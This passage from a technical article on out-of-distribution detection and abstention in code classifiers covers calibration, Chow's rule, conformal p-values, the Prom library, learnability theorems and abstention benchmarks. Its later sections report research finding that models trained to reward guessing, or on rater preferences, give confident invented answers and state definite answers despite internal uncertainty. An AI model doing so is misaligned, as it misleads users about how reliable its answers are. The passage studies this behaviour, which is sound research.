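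| Merge sort | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |

Entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one label. The average prediction is the same for both programs, but on the merge sort each network gives high probability to a different label. The difference in the last column, called mutual information, therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

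The estimate can flag an unfamiliar program only if the networks disagree about it. If both learned that a certain nested loop means "sort", both will give that label to the program that counts out-of-order pairs, with confidence near 0.987, and the mutual information will be close to zero. Training on more answers to the 104 listed exercises might not change this, because none of the networks would have the right label to choose.

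### What calibration promises

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 programs with a confidence of 0.967, about 967 should have the correct label. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups programs by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (share of programs in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 800 programs have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.05.

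A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful for finding errors. The best vulnerability detector that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested labelled 64.3% of functions correctly. If it gave every function a confidence of 0.643, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from the confidence which labels to check.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to improve calibration. It divides all logits by a single number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on held-out programs with known labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the top label never changes, so accuracy can't fall. With T = 1.5, the top probability drops from 0.9994 to 0.967 for the known program with a top logit of 12, and from 0.967 to 0.668 for the web-address parser.

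The parser had no influence on T, so this apparent progress depends on how the classifier behaves on known programs. If the classifier is already calibrated on them, T stays at 1 and its confidence on the parser stays at 0.967. If it is underconfident on them, T falls below 1, and at T = 0.8 its confidence on the parser rises to 0.995.

Calibration is measured as an average over one source of programs, so a classifier calibrated on that source may not be calibrated on another. On unseen exercises, every label is wrong, so a calibrated classifier would need a confidence of zero, but the highest probability from a softmax over 104 classes is at least 1/104 at any temperature. Covariate shift can also break calibration. CodeBERT's accuracy on POJ-104 roughly halved when He and colleagues rewrote the test programs. CodeBERT could be calibrated on both versions only if its average confidence fell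 by the same amount, and fitting a temperature on the original programs gives no reason to expect that.

### Calibration of code models

In *On Calibration of Pre-trained Code Models* (2024), Zhou, Sha and Peng studied five models on four tasks. They found that the models could be overconfident on ordinary test data and were more overconfident on shifted data, where temperature scaling also helped less. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) reviews earlier research, which is divided on whether pre-training itself improves calibration.

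Rathnasuriya and Yang asked whether better calibration helps someone decide which labels to accept. They fine-tuned seven models for vulnerability detection and for a defect task with four labels, then compared 13 measures of uncertainty. For each measure, they plotted the accuracy of the accepted predictions as the model rejects more of the least certain ones. The area under this curve, AUARC, equals the model's overall accuracy if the rejections are random.

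For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, accuracy was 63.3% and AUARC was about 75.4% for several of the uncertainty measures, so uncertainty helps to find errors. Recalibrating one of these measures, entropy, cut its ECE from 12.9% to 2.2% but left AUARC almost unchanged.

A calibration method that only stretches or compresses a score keeps the predictions in the same order, so rejecting a given number of the lowest-scoring predictions removes the same ones before and after calibration. Temperature scaling preserves this order when there are two labels, but it can change the order when there are more, as ODIN does when it uses a very high temperature.

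Mutual information on the defect task is the most extreme case. Recalibration reduced its ECE for CodeBERT from 72.13% to 0.10%. But across the seven models, its AUARC after recalibration was only 77.2% to 84.3%. The models' accuracies without rejection were 76.2% to 85.4%, so rejecting by mutual information was about as good as rejecting at random. Stronger confidence-based measures reached AUARCs of 91.5% to 92.8%.

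The study's results for temperature scaling need more caution, because Rathnasuriya and Yang divided the uncertainty score, rather than the logits, by the temperature T. That could explain why the procedure raised the ECE of CodeBERT's confidence from 14.6% to 20.3% on vulnerability detection. One of their tables also has the same figures for two models, probably because of a copying error. They didn't test shifted data.

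Temperature scaling has given mixed results elsewhere too. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) compares it with Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale. Replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling raised ECE by up to 0.19 in some settings and lowered it by up to 0.12 in others.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label 0 and an abstention d. If the top label is correct with probability p, returning it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when this exceeds d, so the rule is

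abstain if p < 1 − d

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.8. Its confidence on the web-address parser is 0.967, so it assigns a label. The expected penalty at that confidence is 0.033, but the label is wrong, so the actual penalty is 1.

The rule is sound if p is the true probability that the label is right, but softmax confidence leaves out the chance that no label applies. If more than about 17% of the programs with a confidence of 0.967 come from unseen exercises, fewer than 80% of their labels are right, and abstaining on all of them would give a lower expected loss.

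Vulnerability detection also needs to weight different mistakes differently. Suppose a missed flaw has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and a human review 0.05. If q is the probability that a function is vulnerable, the expected loss is q for the label "safe" and 0.1 × (1 − q) for "vulnerable". The best choice is "safe" when q is below 0.05, "vulnerable" when it is above 0.5, and a review in between. A function with a 0.9 probability of being safe should therefore go to a reviewer, while one with a 0.6 probability of being vulnerable can be labeled "vulnerable" without review.

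Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend setting a limit on the errors among accepted predictions, then choosing the threshold that accepts as many as possible within that limit. They choose the threshold on validation data, so the limit may not hold after the data distribution shifts.

### Conformal p-values

Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, but a conformal p-value needs only a ranking. It compares a new program with calibration programs, which come from the known exercises but took no part in training. Any OOD score can measure how strange each program is. The p-value is

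p = (1 + number of calibration programs at least as strange) / (number of calibration programs + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration programs look at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. A detector that flags programs with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag it.

The method guarantees that this detector flags at most 5% of known programs on average, provided that the new program and the calibration programs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might arrive is equally likely. The new program is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking (ties can only raise its p-value). It gets a p-value of 0.05 or less only if it is among the five strangest, which has a 5/100 chance.

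The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration programs, a particular detector's rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. More programs reduce this variation.

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the score is poor. A detector that measured strangeness by the number of lines would still have it, but would miss every unseen program of ordinary length. A detector that uses confidence can also miss unseen programs. If 40 of the 99 calibration programs have a confidence of 0.967 or less, the web-address parser gets a p-value of 41/100, so the detector accepts it. The p-value therefore controls false alarms on known programs but doesn't guarantee how many unseen programs the detector catches. Under covariate shift, the false-alarm guarantee fails too, because programs in a new style aren't exchangeable with the calibration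 programs.

### How Prom decides which predictions to reject

Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, adapted conformal prediction to code. Their open-source library, Prom, sets aside 10% of the training data for calibration, up to 1,000 samples. It then computes two scores for each new prediction:

- **Credibility** is a p-value. Among the calibration programs with the predicted label, it is the share that look at least as strange as the new one.
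- **Confidence**, which here doesn't mean the largest softmax value, depends on how many labels are plausible according to their p-values. It is highest when exactly one label is plausible.

Prom computes both scores with four measures of strangeness. Each measure votes to reject the prediction if both of its scores fall below a threshold, and Prom follows the majority vote.

Prom's credibility differs from the textbook p-value in two ways. It leaves out the 1 in the formula, so 2 of 99 calibration programs give 0.02 instead of 0.03. More importantly, Prom compares the new program mainly with similar ones. It selects the half of the calibration programs whose embeddings are nearest to the new program's, or all of them if there are fewer than 200, and multiplies each one's strangeness by a weight that shrinks with its distance from the new program.

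The new program's own strangeness does not change. Suppose its strangeness is 0.3, and a calibration program has strangeness 0.4 and weight 0.5. The calibration program's adjusted strangeness is 0.2, so it no longer counts as at least as strange as the new program. A program far from all the others therefore gets low credibility, which is useful for detecting unfamiliar code. But the adjustment also lowers the credibility of ordinary programs, so the conformal guarantee on false alarms no longer applies.

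The published formula for confidence is harder to reconcile with the results. With the default settings, it is

confidence = exp(−(x − 1)² / 18)

where x is the number of plausible labels. If no label is plausible, as one would hope for an unseen program, the confidence is still 0.946. That is above the default threshold of 0.9, so Prom would accept the prediction whatever its credibility. On a task with two labels, x can only be 0, 1 or 2, and Prom could never reject anything. Since it did reject predictions on such a task, the experiments must have used other settings or a different rule.

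### Prom's results and relabelling

Wang and colleagues tested Prom with 13 models on five tasks. In three tasks, the model chooses a setting to make a program run faster: how much work each thread on a graphics processor does (thread coarsening), how many loop steps to run at once (loop vectorization), or whether to use the main processor or the graphics processor. In the fourth, the model predicts how fast a compiled neural network will run. In the fifth, it identifies vulnerabilities in C functions.

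The Prom experiments created a shift by training on some collections of programs and testing on others, or on vulnerabilities from later years. Prom then flagged predictions, and the researchers retrained the model with the correct answers for at most 5% of the flagged samples. The figures are average accuracy for vulnerability detection and average performance relative to the best possible result for the other tasks.

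| Task | After the shift | After relabelling and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Thread coarsening | 77.6% | 99.0% |
| Loop vectorization | About 9% below the original level | 1.6% below the original level |
| Choice of processor | 63.1% | 78.9% |
| Vulnerability detection | 13.5% | 72.5% |
| Speed of neural-network code | 53.2% | 80.4% |

On average, Prom flagged 96% of the wrong predictions, and 86% of its flags were correct. Wang and colleagues counted a flag as correct when the model's prediction was wrong, which for the optimisation tasks meant at least 20% off. So although they describe this as detecting "drifting samples", the test measures how well Prom finds errors in shifted data, not how well it recognises unfamiliar programs. Bui's method-naming case study had the same ambiguity, since the flagged methods were difficult but not necessarily OOD.

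The high detection rates are also less informative where most predictions are wrong. Prom flagged every error in vulnerability detection, but the models were right only 13.5% of the time. Flagging every prediction would also have caught every error, and 86.5% of the flags would have been correct. The data contained eight vulnerability types of about equal size, so if the models had to name the type, random guessing would have been right about 12.5% of the time.

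Prom may have flagged every prediction in the task of choosing a processor. It caught 100% of the errors there, with an accuracy of 58% and an F1 score of 0.74. Together, the 100% and the F1 score imply that about 59% of its flags were correct. That is almost the same as its accuracy, and the two are equal when a detector flags everything. The calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over three models.

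The gains from relabelling are large, but Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen samples. In vulnerability detection, most samples in a random selection would also have been errors, so retraining could account for much of the improvement there regardless of which samples Prom selected. Relabelling also assumes that the label set contains the right answer. Someone would have to add a 105th class before the web-address parser could be relabelled correctly.

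### Uncertainty when the code changes

In 2021, Li, Chen and Yang ran an early test of uncertainty methods on shifted code. Besides new developers and projects, they tested later releases of seven Java projects. Method-naming accuracy fell only from 30.0% to 29.1% between 2013 and 2021. But they note that most files in a project stay unchanged between releases, so even a test set seven years newer probably repeats much of the training code and contains little that is unfamiliar.

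A later benchmark from the same group, *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (2024), applied such methods to CodeLlama, Meta's language model for code. The methods generally improved calibration and made errors easier to detect, but none was best by every criterion, and there was a trade-off between effectiveness and computation.

Newer work suggests that a model's internal activations contain more information about its errors than its confidence does, but that this advantage is fragile. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* asks two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether programs they wrote are correct, then tries to predict which of their verdicts are right. One predictor is a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations as it gives its verdict. Predictors are measured by AUROC, which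 here is the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Model | Predictor | Same programming language | New programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 76.1% | 66.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 77.4% | 66.8% |

Confidence performed almost the same in a new language, but it was weak from the start. The probe lost about ten points, which left it only slightly better than confidence on Qwen3-Coder. Another probe used only six directions inside the model, chosen because changing them changes the verdict. It kept an AUROC of 72.8% in a new language on Qwen3-Coder, but had no such advantage on gpt-oss.

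Changing the task reduced performance more. The researchers trained the ordinary probe on algorithmic puzzles and tested it on practical programs that call libraries, then did the reverse. Its AUROC was between 47.6% and 51.6% for both models, no better than guessing.

Even in a new language, the probes mostly identified problems on which the model tends to misjudge programs. When the researchers compared only verdicts on solutions to the same problem, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of about 62%. Someone could use these scores to decide which problems need proper tests, but the scores are much less useful for finding which of ten solutions to one problem the model has misjudged.

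## Whether a model can know that it does not know

Saying that a model knows that it does not know can simply mean that it abstains on the right inputs, such as the web-address parser, and labels the rest. It can also mean that the network's internal state contains the information that no listed exercise applies. Someone with labelled examples could then detect this from the embedding, even if the classifier always returns a label. The most demanding meaning is that the model abstains because of this information, so changing the information would change its decision.

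A detector can abstain on the right inputs without any information about what the programs do. Suppose students on one website indent their code with tabs, students on another use spaces, and a detector rejects every program with spaces.

| Program | Indentation | Right decision | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program, first website | Tabs | Label | Label |
| Web-address parser, second website | Spaces | Reject | Reject |
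| Sorting program, second website | Spaces | Label | Reject |
| Web-address parser, first website | Tabs | Reject | Label |

This detector gets an AUROC of 100% on a test with only the first two kinds of program. But if a formatting tool replaces the parser's spaces with tabs, the detector accepts the parser, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Bui's networks may have relied on cues of this kind, since their training and test outliers both came from CodeNet.

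A model can also fail to abstain even when its internal representations contain the information it needs to do so. The linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained on labelled embeddings separated known from unseen images better than any of the usual OOD scores. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap on different benchmarks. Among language models, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models' internal states encode that a problem has no solution, but their answers often don't state this.

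To show that a model abstains because of such information, researchers would have to change the information inside the network, keep the program the same, and check whether the decision changes. The study of code verdicts in the previous section came close, since it used directions inside a model that alter its verdict on whether code is correct, but that model had no option to abstain. No experiment found so far has run this test on programs outside a label set.

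### Learning to reject without examples

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn OOD detection if the unseen inputs may come from anywhere. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds results for AUROC.

In their setting, a learner receives n labelled examples from the known distribution and none from the unseen one. It must return a rule that gives each input one of K labels or rejects it. If a share α of later inputs is unseen, the rule's risk is

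risk = (1 − α) × average loss on known inputs + α × average loss on unseen inputs

OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's average risk exceeds that of the best available rule by at most ε(n), a bound that shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. The same algorithm and bound must hold for every combination of known distribution, unseen distribution and α that the problem allows.

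If all combinations are possible, no algorithm meets this standard unless the available rules all reject exactly the same inputs. The proof relies on overlap between known and unseen inputs, as with the earlier sine and cosine programs, which can have identical trees. Suppose half of the known programs print the sine table, which is on the list, and all the unseen ones print the cosine table, which isn't. If each wrong decision has a loss of 1, accepting this tree gives an expected loss of α and rejecting it gives 0.5 × (1 − α).

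| Share of unseen programs | Risk if the rule accepts the tree | Risk if it rejects the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The training data are the same in both rows because they contain only known programs, so no amount of training data can determine which row the learner is in. The best compromise is to reject the tree at random about 71% of the time, but in each row the risk is still about 0.25 higher than that of the best rule for that row.

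AUROC doesn't depend on α, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. If the unseen programs might share their trees with either of two known exercises, the best ranking depends on which exercise it is, and the training data again contain no information about that.

Even when known and unseen inputs don't overlap, detection is not learnable if at least one rule rejects each input, a rule can accept an unlimited number of inputs, and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks. Detection is difficult because any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either a known kind that hasn't turned up yet or an unseen kind.

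*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result for inputs described by real numbers. It showed that detection remains impossible even when there is no limit on which rules can be used and some distributions are allowed to require far more training examples than others.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

Both papers also prove that detection becomes learnable under further restrictions:

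- There are finitely many possible inputs, and known and unseen ones don't overlap. A large enough fully connected network can then learn to detect the unseen ones.
- Every unseen input is more than some fixed distance τ from every known one. A detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unseen input, and with enough training examples it rejects few known ones.
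- An equal mixture of known and unseen inputs covers a region fixed in advance, with a density that is nowhere too low or too high, and some available rule makes no mistakes. A part of the region that contains no known inputs must then contain unseen ones.

The first condition partly applies to code, because the number of programs up to a given length is finite. But with 50 kinds of token, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ sequences of 100 tokens, so a guarantee that holds only after the learner has seen a large share of them has no practical use.

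The minimum distance, which nearest-neighbour scores rely on, is more promising, but it can't hold for the text of programs. Changing `>` to `<` can turn an answer to one exercise into an answer to another, while two correct answers to the same exercise may differ in every line. If only one of the two exercises is on the list, the encoder has to separate the two exercises' answers while keeping varied answers to the listed exercise together. But the people training the encoder have no answers to the unlisted exercise, so they can't show it that this token matters.

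These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular website. Garov and Chaudhuri write that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier, such as a gap between known and unseen inputs. But the theorems do rule out a detector that works anywhere without assumptions about its inputs.

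### What confidence and distance measure

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. Whether an input is OOD depends on which distribution it came from, but a classifier trained only on known classes learns only what separates those classes. Its confidence shows how clearly one label stands out from the others, and the distance of an embedding shows how unusual the values of the learned features are. A detector using these scores can therefore miss an unseen input that fits one label clearly and has ordinary features, or flag a known input that is ambiguous and has unusual ones. They conclude that a better scoring formula can't remove these errors.

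Most of the experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Photographs that contain objects from several of these classes are hard to label but still in-distribution. Scores based on the logits ranked unseen images as more unusual than these multi-class photographs only about 60% of the time. Pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as known images, although the networks had no label for them. Across 14 networks and three collections of unseen images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unseen ones.

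The embedding often contained too many directions for Mahalanobis distance to work well. Using only the 32 to 256 most helpful ones raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. The embedding therefore contained the information needed to detect unseen images, but the researchers needed those images to find the best directions, and the best directions for one collection made others harder to detect.

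An experiment on text gives the argument weaker support. A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. Logit-based scores failed to flag at least 95% of these pairs as out-of-distribution. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and the model may have been confident because its predictions were correct.

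Benchmark errors can also look like failures of the method. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark whose "unseen" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper nonetheless presents its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues.

Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. They trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an "unseen" class made of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers measured these resemblances between the names of the classes, not the pictures. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that looked different from the training images but belonged to a known class. A code classifier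 with the same weakness would reject more unseen exercises but also mislabel more unusual answers to known ones.

### Estimating how likely a program is

A generative model estimates the probability of the input itself, without needing any labels. This might seem to solve the problem, since an unseen program should be improbable under a model of the known ones. But Bayes' rule gives the probability that input x is unseen as

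P(unseen | x) = α p_out(x) / (α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x))

and a generative model trained on known inputs estimates only p_in(x). An improbable program may be even less probable among the unseen ones, in which case it is more likely to be known.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. Known numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unseen numbers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability. But if both groups are equally common, 2 is about seven times as likely to be unseen as known, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be known. Using improbability under the perfect model as the OOD score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly put the mean far below zero would reach 92.1%, because it would rank larger numbers as more unusual.

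The same conflict appeared in real embeddings. Mahalanobis distance implicitly models the known embeddings as a normal distribution around each class average, and detection improved steadily as this model was made to fit the known images less well. A diffusion model, the kind that many image generators use, failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

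The probability a model assigns to an input also depends on the level of detail it models. If a collection contains 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed. A model that learned these frequencies would treat dogs as more unusual than cats, which would not help it detect that an aeroplane is out of distribution. Programs have far more incidental variety, so a language model of code could give a correct sorting program a low probability just because it is long or has odd variable names.

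### Imperfect filters and better features

Existing scores can still be useful, because a score can measure something slightly different from what we want to know and still be right most of the time. In CodeS, a confidence score ranked answers to withheld Python exercises as more unusual than answers to known ones 91% of the time. Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how harmful its mistakes are and how common unseen programs are.

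Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of 0.2, and the classifier labels every known program correctly. A filter catches half of the unseen programs and wrongly rejects 5% of the known ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 programs are unseen, labelling everything gives a total penalty of 1,000. Using the filter reduces it to 690, with 500 from missed programs and 190 from 950 abstentions. If only 100 are unseen, the total is 100 without the filter and 159 with it. The filter lowers the total penalty when more than about 2.4% of programs are unseen. This share is the α that Fang and colleagues treat as unknown, and a website could estimate it by checking a random sample of its submissions.

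Knowing the deployment conditions can help in other ways. The developers of a teaching website with 200 exercises and a classifier for 104 of them could add an "other" class trained on old answers to the remaining 96. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class works when its examples represent the inputs the classifier will receive, but they consider this unrealistic in many settings, such as self-driving cars. It is realistic for the teaching website as long as no one adds new exercises.

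They acknowledge that pre-training on more varied data also improves detection. Among the 54 image networks they compared, AUROC was much higher for those pre-trained on a larger collection that included the supposedly unseen classes. Those networks had already seen classes that were missing from the label set. Similarly, a model pre-trained on public code has probably seen many programming exercises outside its label set. Its embedding is therefore more likely to contain the relevant information, but a detector still has to find it. Even for the largest network, the best detection score performed clearly worse than the linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings.

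The errors that Li and colleagues call irreducible are irreducible only for a given network, because a new encoder can separate inputs that the old one merged.

### Language models and lists of labels

A large language model writes its answer as text, so it can reply "none of these" even if no one trained it to reject programs. It can also compare a program with a description of each exercise, though for POJ-104 someone would have to supply the descriptions, because the labels are only numbers. Adding "none of these" to the list of labels resembles adding a 105th class, but the model has learned what the phrase means from ordinary language, which weakens the old objection that nobody can collect examples of everything unknown.

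Developers often remove this option again because software that processes the answers needs one of the expected labels. An instruction to reply with exactly one label from the list pushes the model to choose. A restricted decoder forces it to. The decoder is the procedure that picks each token of the answer, and a restricted one sets the probability of everything outside the list to zero and rescales the rest. If each label is a single token, the result is

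new probability of label k = p(k) / (sum of p over the listed labels)

Suppose the model reads the web-address parser and gives 0.97 to "none of these", 0.028 to "sort" and 0.002 to all the other labels together. After the restriction to the listed labels, "sort" has a probability of 0.028/0.030, or 0.93. The output looks like a confident classification, even though the model gave the whole list a probability of only 0.03. As with softmax, the 0.93 is conditional on one of the listed labels being correct.

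Vulnerability detection needs a different option. For the earlier function that copies `n` bytes, the useful reply would be that its safety depends on its callers.

### When guessing pays

Training may discourage a model from abstaining even when it has that option. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess that is right with probability p therefore earns p on average, or about 0.01 for a random guess among 104 labels, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

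If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, the same threshold as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to move towards this kind of scoring. They expect separate tests for false statements to help little, because developers would still optimise their models for the main benchmarks.

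Unlike "I don't know", "none of these" can be the correct answer and earn the point. But in the standard POJ-104 test, every program solves a listed exercise, so "none of these" is always wrong. Tuning a language model on such tests can therefore train it never to give that answer.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pre-training causes some errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, and shows that the model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. The number that POJ-104 assigns to an exercise is arbitrary in this way, whereas what a program does follows from its code.

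Later training on human preferences can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model can receive a higher reward for a plausible invented answer than for "I don't know."

### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether language models abstain. The researchers gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary details. For several sets of mathematics and science questions, the researchers removed those details by deleting everything before the final question. This is similar to showing a vulnerability detector a function without its callers.

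The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Models abstained on nearly all of these questions in one dataset and almost none in another, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. Letting them reason longer raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made them abstain even less.

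In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, which fits the argument about guessing. For code, this could mean a trade-off between abstaining and detecting unfamiliar flaws, since reasoning training helped VulnLLM-R find flaws in unfamiliar categories. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it teaches them to reason about uncertainty.

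Another language model classified each answer as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human judgement on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models mean little. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. None of the datasets concerns code classification, so the results don't show how often a language model would reject a program that matches none of the exercises on a list.

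CodeS could provide such a test. Researchers could give a language model descriptions of the 65 training exercises in Python75 and ask it to label answers to both those and the ten withheld exercises, with and without the option "none of these". They would need to report errors on both groups, because a model that always chose "none of these" would handle every withheld exercise correctly. Formatting all the programs with the same tool would remove clues from indentation. The model may have read many of these exercises in pre-training, so the test would show whether it uses the option correctly, not whether it recognises unfamiliar code. Adding exercises published after its training ended would help to test whether it does.

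To learn more about why the model abstains, the researchers could take a program for which it answered "none of these", add the description of the matching exercise to the list, and ask again about the same program. A model that compared the program with the list should switch to the new label, while one that reacted to the program's style would probably answer "none of these" again.
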